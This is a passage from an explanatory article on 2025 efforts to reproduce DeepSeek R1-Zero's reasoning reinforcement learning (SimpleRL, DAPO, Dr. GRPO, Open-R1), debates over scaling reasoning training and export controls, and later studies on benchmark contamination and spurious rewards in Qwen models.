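Jiayi Pan, who led the work, claimed to have reproduced R1-Zero "in the CountDown game". The Independent mentioned the game in its headline, *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game*, but reported in its opening sentence that the team had reproduced DeepSeek's "viral AI chatbot" for that price. The $30 paid for a model trained on one kind of puzzle. This showed that the basic effect didn't depend on DeepSeek's hardware or a model of R1's size, but it didn't show how well the method would work on hard mathematics.

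### Competition mathematics with small models

A day later, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) published SimpleRL, which used real mathematics problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba had specialised for maths, on 8,000 problems from MATH. They had run many of the experiments before R1 came out, so SimpleRL was partly an independent discovery. They reported that long chains of thought and self-reflection emerged even with so little data.

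Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, later tested the SimpleRL model on the 2024 AIME. It solved eight of the 30 problems (26.7%), while its base model, given a standard prompt, solved five (16.7%).

Another project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, used 57,000 questions and PPO instead of GRPO. In the same tests, its 7-billion-weight model scored 79.2% on a 500-problem selection from MATH, compared with 78.2% for SimpleRL's model, but only 13.3% on AIME. SimpleRL had also used PPO, so the success of both projects supports DeepSeek's finding that a well-tuned PPO can come close to GRPO.

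Luo, Tan and colleagues set DeepScaleR a more modest target than R1. They said in their title that a model with 1.5 billion weights had surpassed o1-preview, which scored far below R1 on AIME.

### DAPO and the missing details

DeepSeek's January paper explained the reward and gave the GRPO formula, but it left out many of the settings. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed how much such details could matter. The team, from Tsinghua University and TikTok's parent company ByteDance, started with Qwen2.5-32B, the base model DeepSeek had used to compare reinforcement learning with distillation. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run had reached 47% on the 2024 AIME, but the DAPO team reached only 30% with plain GRPO.

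Four changes to GRPO closed the gap. They start from the version in *DeepSeekMath*, which calculates the clipped ratio separately for each token, then averages the results over the tokens in each rollout, and then over the rollouts in the group.

**Asymmetric clipping.** During plain GRPO training, the model soon put too much probability on a few tokens, and some groups contained nearly identical rollouts, which left little to compare. Yu and colleagues blamed the upper clipping limit, which restricts unlikely tokens much more than likely ones. At the usual setting of 0.2, the training objective gives no benefit for raising a token's probability from 1% to more than 1.2% in one round of training, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%.

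The team raised the upper limit to 0.28. If a token's probability started at 1% and rose by the maximum allowed in ten successive rounds, it would reach about 6% under the old limit and about 12% under the new one. The team kept the lower limit at 0.2, because loosening it would have let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero.

**Dropping groups with no signal.** A group whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong gives no training signal, and more groups become all correct as the model improves. If the model solves a problem 98% of the time, about 72% of its groups of 16 rollouts will be all correct. DAPO discards all-correct and all-wrong groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full. This requires more rollouts but took little extra time overall, because the longest responses determine how long each round takes and the model needed fewer rounds.

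Plain GRPO averages the loss within each rollout first, so a token in a 10,000-token rollout counts only a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token rollout. As a result, the model learns less from good long reasoning and gets too small a penalty for long stretches of gibberish. DAPO uses a token-level loss, which averages over all the tokens in the group so that each one counts equally.

As with R1-Zero, a response that hit the length cap would normally have counted as wrong, even if its reasoning was sound. Yu and colleagues first left these responses out of the update, which made training more stable. They then added a length penalty that is zero up to 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to −1 over the next 4,096. In DAPO a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct response of 18,432 tokens would lose 0.5 and still earn 0.5.

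The team added the changes one at a time, splitting the treatment of long responses into two:

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024, average of 32 runs |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + leaving out rollouts that hit the cap | 36% |
| + asymmetric clipping | 38% |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% |
| + token-level loss | 42% |
| + dropping groups with no signal | 50% |

The individual gains are less informative than the total because each depends on which changes were already in place, and most are worth less than one AIME problem. Token-level loss added only one point, and the team valued it mostly for making training more stable.

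DAPO also dropped GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference model, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from it. DeepSeek had regularly updated the reference model, which had a similar effect.

The team also had to make its own dataset. It collected 17,000 mathematics problems and had a language model rewrite those with awkward answers so that every answer was a whole number. In its example, the original problem is to find the smallest x that satisfies an equation. The rewritten problem gives the form of the answer as k − m√n, and the task is to find k + m + n, which is 19. The paper gives the original answer as 11 − 2√6, but solving the equation gives 11 − 6√2. The sum is 19 either way, so a model that made the same mistake would still have earned the reward.

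### DAPO against DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight run

DAPO's final score was three points higher than DeepSeek's, a difference of less than one AIME problem, so it is safest to call the scores a match. DAPO's claim to have needed only half as many training steps is more interesting.

DeepSeek's run used 512 responses per step. DAPO used the same number per update, generating 8,192 responses at a time and making 16 updates from them. Half of DeepSeek's steps would therefore mean about 2.6 million responses, not counting the groups that DAPO generated and threw away. Because of those groups, the saving in computing was smaller than the saving in steps. Yu and colleagues do not report GPU-hours.

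The two runs also had different aims. DeepSeek trained its model on mathematics, code and science, while DAPO trained only on mathematics and tuned its method on the same exam whose score it reports. DeepSeek's model may well be better outside mathematics. DAPO's more lasting contribution is its released code and data, which let others check the result and build on it.

### Two biases in GRPO

Four days after DAPO was published, Liu and colleagues published a more theoretical criticism of GRPO, arguing that two of the divisions in its formula distort what the model learns.

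The first is the division by response length, which DAPO had also changed. Take a group of 16 rollouts with four correct, where each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO spreads that advantage over the tokens:

| Rollout | Tokens | Advantage | Advantage per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 1,000 | +1.73 | +0.00173 |
| Correct, long | 10,000 | +1.73 | +0.00017 |
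| Wrong, short | 1,000 | −0.58 | −0.00058 |
| Wrong, long | 10,000 | −0.58 | −0.00006 |

Training therefore favours shorter responses when the answer is correct and longer ones when it is wrong. When a model can't solve a problem, a longer response reduces the penalty on each token. Liu and colleagues found the same length bias in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, including those behind SimpleRL and Open-Reasoner-Zero, although PPO's formula does not contain it.

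The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 8 of 16 rollouts are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the division raises the total size of the advantages, ignoring signs, from 8 to 16. If 15 are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.24, and the total rises from 1.9 to 7.7. A question the model has almost mastered thus goes from about a quarter of the evenly split question's influence to about half. A question the model almost always fails gains influence in the same way, though there the extra weight on a rare success may be useful.

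Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". They compared it with ordinary GRPO on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. With Dr. GRPO, the model's wrong answers were much shorter and its test scores were about the same, so the main benefit was saving tokens.

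The formula may have caused part of R1-Zero's growth in response length, but the paper's measurements give this idea only limited support. On 500 MATH questions, DeepSeek's base model averaged 621 characters for correct responses and 1,039 for incorrect ones, while R1-Zero averaged 4,965 and 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, whereas the length bias should have made incorrect responses grow faster. The comparison is imperfect because R1-Zero solves harder questions than the base model, and these need longer answers. Still, most of the growth probably had some other cause.

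For their main result, Liu and colleagues applied Dr. GRPO to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the harder problems in MATH. Training took 27 hours on eight GPUs, and the model scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME. Because the base model could handle only about 4,000 tokens at once, they limited responses to 3,000. R1 averaged nearly three times that limit on competition problems, so this was a good small mathematics model, but it did not yet reason at R1's length.

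### One recipe, ten base models

Later in March, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, applied one simple recipe to ten base models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families. Each run used about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH and rewarded only the final answer. All ten models improved on average across six mathematics benchmarks, but much less consistently on AIME:

| Base model | Six-benchmark average, before → after | AIME 2024 (average of 32 runs), before → after |
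|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 10.6% → 22.0% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 27.6% → 49.6% | 0.5% → 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 37.2% → 59.5% | 8.6% → 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 45.9% → 61.9% | 4.5% → 27.2% |

The last row comes from a different team, which trained the same base model with a simple recipe and also ended up near 30%. This makes it less likely that Yu and colleagues had just set up their DAPO baseline badly.

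The experiments also turned up practical rules that DeepSeek's paper had not spelled out:

- The problems have to suit the model. An older Mistral model with 7 billion weights broke down when trained on the hardest problems, because it hardly ever earned a reward. Qwen's 7-billion-weight model did worse on easy problems than on hard ones.
- Strict formatting rules can ruin training. When Zeng and colleagues penalised responses that didn't put the answer in a box, the Llama model's responses grew longer without becoming more accurate. Many of its attempts had been punished for their layout, whatever the mathematics was like.
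- Larger groups help. After 100 steps, groups of 32 rollouts gave an average score about 6 points higher than groups of 8, while groups of 4 made training unstable.
- Ordinary supervised fine-tuning beforehand can do harm. The Mistral Small model averaged 49.6% when reinforcement learning started from the base model. After 200 steps of fine-tuning on a general dataset, the same reinforcement learning reached only 38.9%.

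The last finding is compatible with DeepSeek's cold start, which used long chains of thought as examples. Zeng and colleagues used conventional short responses, and the model explored less after imitating them.

They also scored AIME in two ways. Their Qwen2.5-Math model scored 40.0% with one response per problem but 24.0% when averaged over 32 responses, a difference of nearly five problems. This gap is a reason for caution about the smaller reproductions. SimpleRL's 26.7% and Dr. GRPO's 43.3% come from one response per problem, so neither is directly comparable with DAPO's 50%. Most of the projects also relied on Qwen models, which later researchers suspected had been trained on some of the test questions.

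### What Open-R1 finished

Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large share of the world's openly released models, had the broadest ambition. Fortune (2025) reported in early February that its Open-R1 project would fill in what DeepSeek had withheld, beginning with the post-training, and expected to have a first end-to-end demonstration within a few weeks. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) sets out three steps:

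1. Make a dataset from R1's responses and use it to reproduce DeepSeek's distilled students.
2. Reproduce the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, which would probably require large new datasets.
3. Take a base model through the whole multi-stage process.

The project completed step 1 on 26 May 2025, with a dataset of 350,000 verified responses from R1. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on these responses did about as well as DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. It scored higher on AIME (52.7% to 51.3%) and LiveCodeBench (39.4% to 37.4%), but lower on MATH (89.0% to 93.5%). In May 2026, the project's page still marked only step 1 as complete. The project provides working code for GRPO, but no finished counterpart to R1-Zero or R1.

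Hugging Face also retested the student models DeepSeek had released. Most scores were close to DeepSeek's, but some differed more. The 70-billion-weight Llama model, for example, scored 63.0% on AIME, compared with the 70.0% DeepSeek had reported. The tests confirmed that the released models were roughly as good as DeepSeek claimed, but couldn't confirm how DeepSeek had trained them.

### How close they came to R1

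None of these reinforcement learning runs came near R1 on AIME:

| Model | Method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, 7 billion weights | Reinforcement learning | 26.7% (one response) |
| Dr. GRPO, 7 billion | Reinforcement learning | 43.3% (one response) |
| DAPO, 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | 50% |
| Open-R1, 7 billion | Distillation from R1 | 52.7% |
| R1-Zero, 671 billion | Reinforcement learning | 77.9% |
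| R1, 671 billion | Full pipeline | 79.8% |

DAPO matched DeepSeek's experiment at the same size, which is good evidence that DeepSeek's account of that experiment was sound. None of the groups applied the method to a model close to R1's size, so the evidence for R1-Zero's training still came from DeepSeek. The one Open-R1 result that beat R1 relied on distillation. A 32-billion-weight model trained on R1's solutions to competitive programming problems outscored R1 on very hard problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics.

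Open-R1 and DAPO started from a finished base model made by Alibaba. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3, released in November 2025, is a much more complete open reconstruction of a reasoning model because the institute published the data and code for its base model too. Olmo 3 was not meant to copy R1, and its 32 billion weights are about a twentieth of R1's total.

A complete pipeline also takes far more compute than the small reproductions. Olmo 3's post-training alone took about 221,000 GPU-hours, roughly a thousand times as many as the Dr. GRPO run, and its base model took about five times as many as the post-training. Outsiders can search Olmo 3's training text for the questions on a test to see whether the model was trained on them, which they can't do for any project built on Qwen.

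## Early 2025: the argument that reasoning RL is a cheap new way to scale

Most of the reproductions used small models, but the argument over what R1 implied was about large ones. Many people concluded that developers now had a second way to turn computing into better AI, alongside pre-training, and had barely begun to spend money on it. If so, AI could improve quickly even if pre-training slowed down. The argument combines four claims:

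1. Reasoning RL is cheap. It cost DeepSeek little compared with the base model.
2. It is reproducible. Several developers got it working within months, so no company can keep it to itself.
3. It is scalable. Spending ten or a thousand times as much will make the models much better.
4. It is general. The gains will spread beyond mathematics and programming to most valuable work.

R1 was direct evidence that the method was cheap and that a competitor of OpenAI could reproduce it. The belief that the method would also scale and generalise was an extrapolation.

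### Amodei's "crossover point"

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, begins his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* by observing that spending more on training gives steadily better models. In his made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better techniques lower the cost of reaching each level every year, by a factor he guesses is about four. Every so often, developers also find something new to scale. From 2020 to 2023 they mainly scaled pre-training, and in 2024 they added reasoning RL.

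Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on reasoning RL because it was new, and that spending "$1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." Companies were already working to raise that spending to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. He called this period a "crossover point", when a powerful method is early on its scaling curve and can improve quickly.

Amodei thought R1 was "probably very cheap" to make for a company that already had DeepSeek-V3, which he considered the real innovation. He argued that several companies with strong base models could make good reasoning models for the time being, because even the leaders were spending little on this kind of training. He expected this to end soon, as everyone spent more.

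Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), of the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, gave a similar explanation in *DeepSeek Debates* for how fast DeepSeek had caught up. They thought reasoning offered easier gains for less computing than pre-training did, and expected the gap between developers to widen once the leaders learned to scale it. But they doubted that R1 had been very cheap, and suspected that DeepSeek's paper omitted how much computing it used in order to hide how many GPUs the company had. DeepSeek's later figures contradict their doubts about the cost, although outsiders can't audit them.

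Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, supported the claim of reproducibility. In a statement quoted in the LessWrong post *DeepSeek*, he said DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Chen knew how OpenAI had trained o1 and had little reason to flatter a competitor, so this is good evidence that the two methods overlapped. He also said OpenAI intended to "push compute aggressively" into both pre-training and reasoning.

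### From R1 to short timelines

Benjamin Todd, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used R1 to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be close. AGI here means a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people. His early 2025 post *Teaching AI to reason* points out that DeepSeek had succeeded with roughly the simplest version of the method, which suggested there was much left to try. He estimated that R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million. The largest companies could afford to spend $1 billion.

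Todd didn't expect a shortage of data to be an obstacle, because developers could train each new model on its predecessor's correct solutions, as DeepSeek had done in R1's third stage, and each model would solve harder problems than the last. This produces plenty of solutions, but someone still has to find problems that are hard enough and varied enough, with answers a program can check.

The most important step in Todd's argument concerns AI research. AI researchers work on computers, can often measure their results, and spend much of their time on software engineering, a skill that reasoning RL seemed to improve in models. On a set of difficult research engineering problems from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, simple agents built on o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than human experts when both had two hours. The experts did better when both had four hours or more. Todd thought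 that with a better base model, up to a thousand times as much reinforcement learning, and better software for running agents, the agents could be ahead at 8 or 16 hours within two years. He estimated a roughly 50% chance that this would start a feedback loop, with AI speeding up the research that improves it.

R1 affected people's forecasts because reasoning RL gave developers another way to make progress. In late 2024 many observers thought progress from larger pre-training runs was slowing, which would have been a reason to expect AGI later. Todd wrote that combining reasoning RL with agents "could be a straight shot to AGI in two years", though he thought AI that could do most knowledge work would probably take longer, partly because of problems with reliability and perception.

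He made the case at greater length in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, first published in March 2025. It recommends *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AGI arrives soon because AI automates AI research, but describes it as one possible future, not a prediction of the most likely one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more definite. Also in March 2025, in an interview excerpt that Willison reproduced, he spoke of systems in late 2026 or early 2027 with intellectual abilities that "match or exceed Nobel Prize winners".

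R1 supports only the early steps of this argument. It showed that a small amount of reinforcement learning could make a model much better at mathematics. Other evidence was needed to judge whether a thousand times as much would produce a useful research engineer, and whether many such engineers would start a feedback loop.

### How long cheap gains could last

In January 2025 DeepSeek had not published what R1 cost to train, so Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, estimated it from the paper. He multiplied about 8,000 training steps by 65,536 rollouts per step and 4,000 tokens per rollout to get about 2 trillion tokens. With 37 billion active weights and 8 operations per weight per token, that comes to about 6 × 10²³ operations, or roughly $1 million of GPU time. Pre-training V3 had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many.

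Erdil had taken the number of rollouts from *DeepSeekMath* and warned that it was his largest uncertainty. The warning was justified, because R1-Zero used only 512 per step. DeepSeek later reported that turning the base model into R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.79 million for V3. At $2 per GPU-hour, the 147,000 hours cost $294,000, less than a third of Erdil's estimate.

These figures give an idea of when reasoning RL would stop being a minor expense. The table keeps the base model the same and increases only the computing spent on turning it into a reasoning model:

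| Reasoning training, compared with R1 | GPU-hours for reasoning | Total with base model | Reasoning's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.15 million | 2.9 million | 5% |
| 10× | 1.5 million | 4.3 million | 35% |
| 19× | 2.8 million | 5.6 million | 50% |
| 100× | 15 million | 17 million | 84% |
| 1,000× | 147 million | 150 million | 98% |

The first tenfold increase in reasoning training adds only 45% to the total training cost, so a developer could make it almost at once. The second multiplies the total by about four, and the third by nearly nine. At about 19 times R1's level, reasoning training costs as much as the base model. Beyond that, a developer can't increase reasoning training much without increasing its whole budget by a similar factor.

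Companies with larger budgets than DeepSeek's had more room to scale up reasoning training. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, from May 2025, put the largest training runs at more than 10²⁶ operations, over 160 times Erdil's estimate for R1's reinforcement learning. OpenAI released o3 four months after its predecessor, o1, with probably ten times as much reasoning training. According to the article, if developers kept increasing reasoning training tenfold every few months, it would reach the scale of the largest runs within about a year. Its growth would then slow to about 4× a year, the growth rate of total training compute.

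That would be a sharp slowdown. If every tenfold increase in reasoning training improves a model by about the same amount, as OpenAI's chart for o1 suggested, then growth of 10× every four months brings that improvement every four months, while growth of 4× a year brings it about every 20 months. Better algorithms or better training problems could still speed up progress, but extra spending would contribute less than before.

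The article raised other doubts about scaling. Developers might run out of suitable problems, or need many expensive experiments to learn which problems and rewards work. It still concluded that o3 was very unlikely to be the limit. Todd's 2026 update to his 80,000 Hours article accepts the budget constraint, saying that reinforcement learning now takes up most training compute and will grow only as fast as the total.

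### Three more sceptical readings

Some of R1's gain may have come from a one-time discovery. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published almost a year after o1, attributes that model's improvement to a major algorithmic innovation rather than a large increase in training compute. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out skills that the base model already has, as Muennighoff and colleagues suggested fine-tuning does, further gains would be much harder to get. In early results, o3 did substantially better than o1 in mathematics, science and programming, which suggested that the gains were not yet exhausted. OpenAI disclosed too little to show how much of that improvement came from the extra compute.

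Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* (2025) that the gains would continue but remain narrow. He expected reasoning RL to work best on what he called pure reasoning tasks, which are well covered in the base model's training data and have solutions that are easy to check. He gave a 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would be better than the best human mathematicians at proving arbitrary theorems.

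But he thought it would be harder to train models for most valuable work. A model can read instructions for video editing software, for example, but written sources don't fully capture an editor's sense of whether a cut works, and paying someone to judge every attempt is expensive. Training a robot arm is slow because one attempt at loading a dishwasher can take minutes. Barnett therefore expected reliable computer-using agents to arrive well after superhuman mathematicians.

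Barnett and Todd agreed about mathematics but disagreed about AI research. Todd emphasised that AI research happens on computers and has measurable results. Barnett replied, in effect, that much of it still depends on experiments, which can be slow and expensive, and he didn't expect reasoning models to automate the whole process within a few years. METR's results fitted both views, since the agents did well on defined engineering problems but people did better when they had more time. If Barnett was right, reasoning RL could keep scaling without starting the feedback loop that the shortest timelines depended on.

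Investors worried that the industry might need fewer chips if DeepSeek could do so much with so little. Shares in NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by about 17%. Amodei found this baffling. He estimated that a model as good as the leading American ones of a year earlier should by then have cost about a quarter as much to train. He judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind those American models on the scaling curve, so even an eightfold saving would have been on trend. He argued that companies had always put such savings into training better models because better models were worth so much. Patel and colleagues reported that demand for DeepSeek's models was already affecting the price of NVIDIA's chips.

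A more efficient technique lets a company match last year's model for less money, but it also lets a company get more from a large computing budget. The investors' worry makes sense only if customers would be satisfied with last year's model, or if spending more on the new method would soon stop helping. Amodei and Chen had a commercial interest in denying both, although that doesn't make them wrong.

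### The split over export controls

The United States had restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. DeepSeek still came close to o1 within four months of o1's announcement, and some people concluded that the controls weren't working. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, had mentioned the chip ban in his first article on R1 but focused on distillation and on reasoning learned through pure reinforcement learning. A week later he admitted that he had completely failed to anticipate how much the news would affect the debate about the United States and China.

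Amodei drew the opposite conclusion from the same events, as OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* reported. He had called for stronger export controls a few weeks earlier and thought R1 made them more important. According to press reports, DeepSeek had about 50,000 NVIDIA Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. He guessed the major American companies had only two or three times as many. On those numbers, DeepSeek had not overcome a severe chip shortage, so its success did not show that chips were unimportant.

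The reported collection included H800s, H20s and H100s. The H800 had been legal to export until October 2023, and the weaker H20 still was. The H100 had been banned from the start, so any that DeepSeek owned had probably been smuggled, though NVIDIA said DeepSeek's work complied fully with the rules. Amodei took the mixture as a sign that the controls were having an effect, because otherwise DeepSeek would have bought only H100s.

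His main argument rested on a forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that a country might hide $1 billion of chip purchases but would struggle to hide $100 billion. He thought the United States and its allies might gain a lasting lead if China couldn't get millions of chips. If it could, both sides would have such systems, and he feared that China would put more of its effort into military uses.

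People who agreed about what DeepSeek had done could still disagree about export controls, because they had different ideas of what the controls were meant to prevent. If the aim was to stop a Chinese company from making a model like o1, the controls had failed. Amodei thought they were meant to stop Chinese companies from building much larger clusters, and R1 was not evidence of whether they would. His case also depends on reasoning RL continuing to scale. If its gains ran out after a few million dollars of training, a company with 50,000 chips could obtain nearly all of those gains.

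Chip controls also do little to restrict models that already exist. Clark titled an issue of his newsletter *DeepSeek means AI proliferation is guaranteed* (2025), two days before his colleague Amodei's essay appeared. According to Willison, Clark was struck by how few samples it took to distil R1. A lack of chips might keep a developer from training the next leading model, but not from distilling R1 into a small one.

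## Spring and summer 2025: doubts about the small reproductions

The claim that R1's method was easy to reproduce rested mostly on experiments with small Qwen models. In the spring and summer of 2025, researchers retested these models, checked whether Qwen had memorised the test questions, and repeated the training with other base models and with deliberately useless rewards. Many of the published gains shrank, and some depended little on the reward.

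### How far a 30-question score moves

A model's AIME score varies from run to run. If a model had a 30% chance of answering each of the 30 questions from 2024 correctly, its score would have a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30), or about 8 percentage points. In practice, a model gets some questions right on almost every run and others wrong on almost every run, which reduces the variation, but the score from a single run can still be far from the model's average.

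Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the sampling. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, though those in their final AIME results are mostly between 2 and 7. Moving a model to a different computer cluster changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. They then retested many published models with the same software and averaged ten runs for each AIME score:

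| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base model | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| With SimpleRL-Zoo's training | 22.7% | 10.7% | 76.9% |
| With Dr. GRPO | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |
| Alibaba's own post-trained version | 15.7% | 10.7% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base model | 3.3% | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| With Open-Reasoner-Zero's training | 19.7% | 15.7% | 83.9% |
| Alibaba's own post-trained version | 12.3% | 7.3% | 77.1% |
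| R1's 1.5-billion-weight student | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| With DeepScaleR's training | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |

The Dr. GRPO model had scored 43.3% on the 2024 exam with one response per problem, but it averaged 28.0% when Hochlehnert and colleagues retested it. The SimpleRL-Zoo model scored close to the 24.0% its developers had reported. However, its developers had measured the base model at 8.6%, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured it at 20.7%, so the improvement over the base model shrank from 15 points to 2.

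Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made the same complaint about a group of reinforcement learning papers. These papers reported lower starting scores than other researchers had obtained from the same models with ordinary prompts. As with R1-Zero, whose starting score was also low, some of the apparent gain may have come from the model adapting to the prompt.

Open-Reasoner-Zero and DeepScaleR held up well, including on the newer exam. Most other attempts to improve R1's distilled models with reinforcement learning made no significant difference. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning gave more reliable gains.

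Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had overfitted models to the 2024 exam, because the models' gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 one. I think they blame reinforcement learning too much. The Qwen2.5-Math base model fell from 20.7% to 8.7% between the two exams without any reinforcement learning, so much of the problem was probably already there.

### Test questions in Qwen's training data

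Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for this directly. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem and checked whether it could write the rest word for word:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 edition | 0% | 0% |

In one example, a general-purpose Qwen2.5 model was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It supplied the rest of the question, which was about how many values of n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and then worked out the correct answer, 7. The mathematics model answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems correctly, even though the question itself had been cut off.

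These results are hard to explain unless Qwen's training data included the problems, often with their solutions. The sharp drop on tests published after the model was trained also suggests this. The results don't show how much of Qwen's ordinary score comes from memory, since a model can memorize a problem and still be able to solve it. But they make MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME poor tests of whether reinforcement learning has taught a Qwen model anything.

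### Rewards that ignored the right answer

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO several times on the same problems, changing only what earned a reward. For the "wrong answer" run, they found problems on which the model's majority vote was wrong and rewarded responses that gave that answer. For the random run, every response had a 50% chance of a reward, whatever it contained.

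| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points | 15.3 points |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Chance | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

On the 2025 AIME, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. With the useless rewards, Llama models and OLMo 2 (an earlier generation of the Allen Institute's open models) mostly stayed level or got worse, though OLMo 2 improved with correct rewards.

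A low starting score explains part of this. The model began at 49.4% on MATH-500, and random rewards raised it to 70.8% while correct rewards raised it to 78.5%. Liu and colleagues had scored 69.0% with the same base model, without training it, by leaving out the usual chat formatting around the question. Against that baseline, random rewards added about 2 points and correct rewards about 10. These figures are rough because the two teams' tests weren't identical. Shao and colleagues also found the model so sensitive to its prompt that irrelevant placeholder text could raise its starting score.

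The training also made Qwen2.5-Math write Python code more often. Before training, the model wrote code in 65% of its responses and then predicted what the code would print, since it had no way to run it. It got 61% of these responses right, compared with 35% of those without code. Random rewards raised the share with code to about 95%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, while the same sentence lowered a Llama model's score by almost 22.

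Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's clipping makes random rewards favour habits that are already common. Without clipping, random rewards should push a habit down as often as up. With clipping limits of 20% either way, once a token's probability falls more than 20% below its value when the model wrote the rollout, GRPO ignores further penalties but still counts rewards, so on average training pushes the probability back up. If the probability rises more than 20% above that value, GRPO ignores rewards but still counts penalties. A token that starts at 50% can cross either limit, so the two effects roughly cancel. A token that starts at 85% can't rise by 20%, because that would take it to 102%, so only the upward push remains. When the team removed the clipping, results varied randomly between runs, with some improving and others getting worse.

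Wu and colleagues thought the high-probability tokens were mostly memorised answers. To test this, they generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, which Qwen couldn't have seen, and gave partial credit for close answers. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made the model collapse.

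This is good evidence that memorisation matters, but long sums with decimal answers differ from competition problems in other ways, and Qwen's habits may have been less useful for them. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) later got gains from random rewards on synthetic problems, where leaked answers can't be the explanation. They used versions of OLMo 2 saved before and during mid-training, a stage after the main pre-training in which developers keep training the model to predict text, but on material closer to its later tasks.

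In one experiment, researchers trained two saved versions of a model on the same responses with the same random rewards, 16 times each. The version from the start of mid-training gained 13.7 points on average, and the one from just before mid-training gained 2.9. The results varied a lot from run to run, but something about the later version made it easier to improve even without useful feedback. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, still treats the cause as unresolved and mentions an objection that the clipping effect is too small to matter.

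Whatever the cause, a rise in Qwen's MATH-500 score is weak evidence that a new training method works. Researchers need to compare the method with training on random rewards, or try it on another model family.

### Checking and backtracking before training

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, asked why the same training helps some models much more than others. They used TinyZero's code to train a Qwen and a Llama base model, each with 3 billion weights, on Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

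The researchers used another model to look for four habits in the responses: checking a result, backtracking from a failed attempt, setting a smaller goal first, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, Qwen's scores rose as checking and backtracking became more common, while Llama rarely did either.

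To test whether the habits caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display them. Llama then matched or beat Qwen under the same reinforcement learning. It did just as well when every solution in the fine-tuning data was wrong but showed the right habits. When the examples contained only placeholder text of the same length, Llama's accuracy stayed at around 30–35%, so longer responses alone weren't enough.

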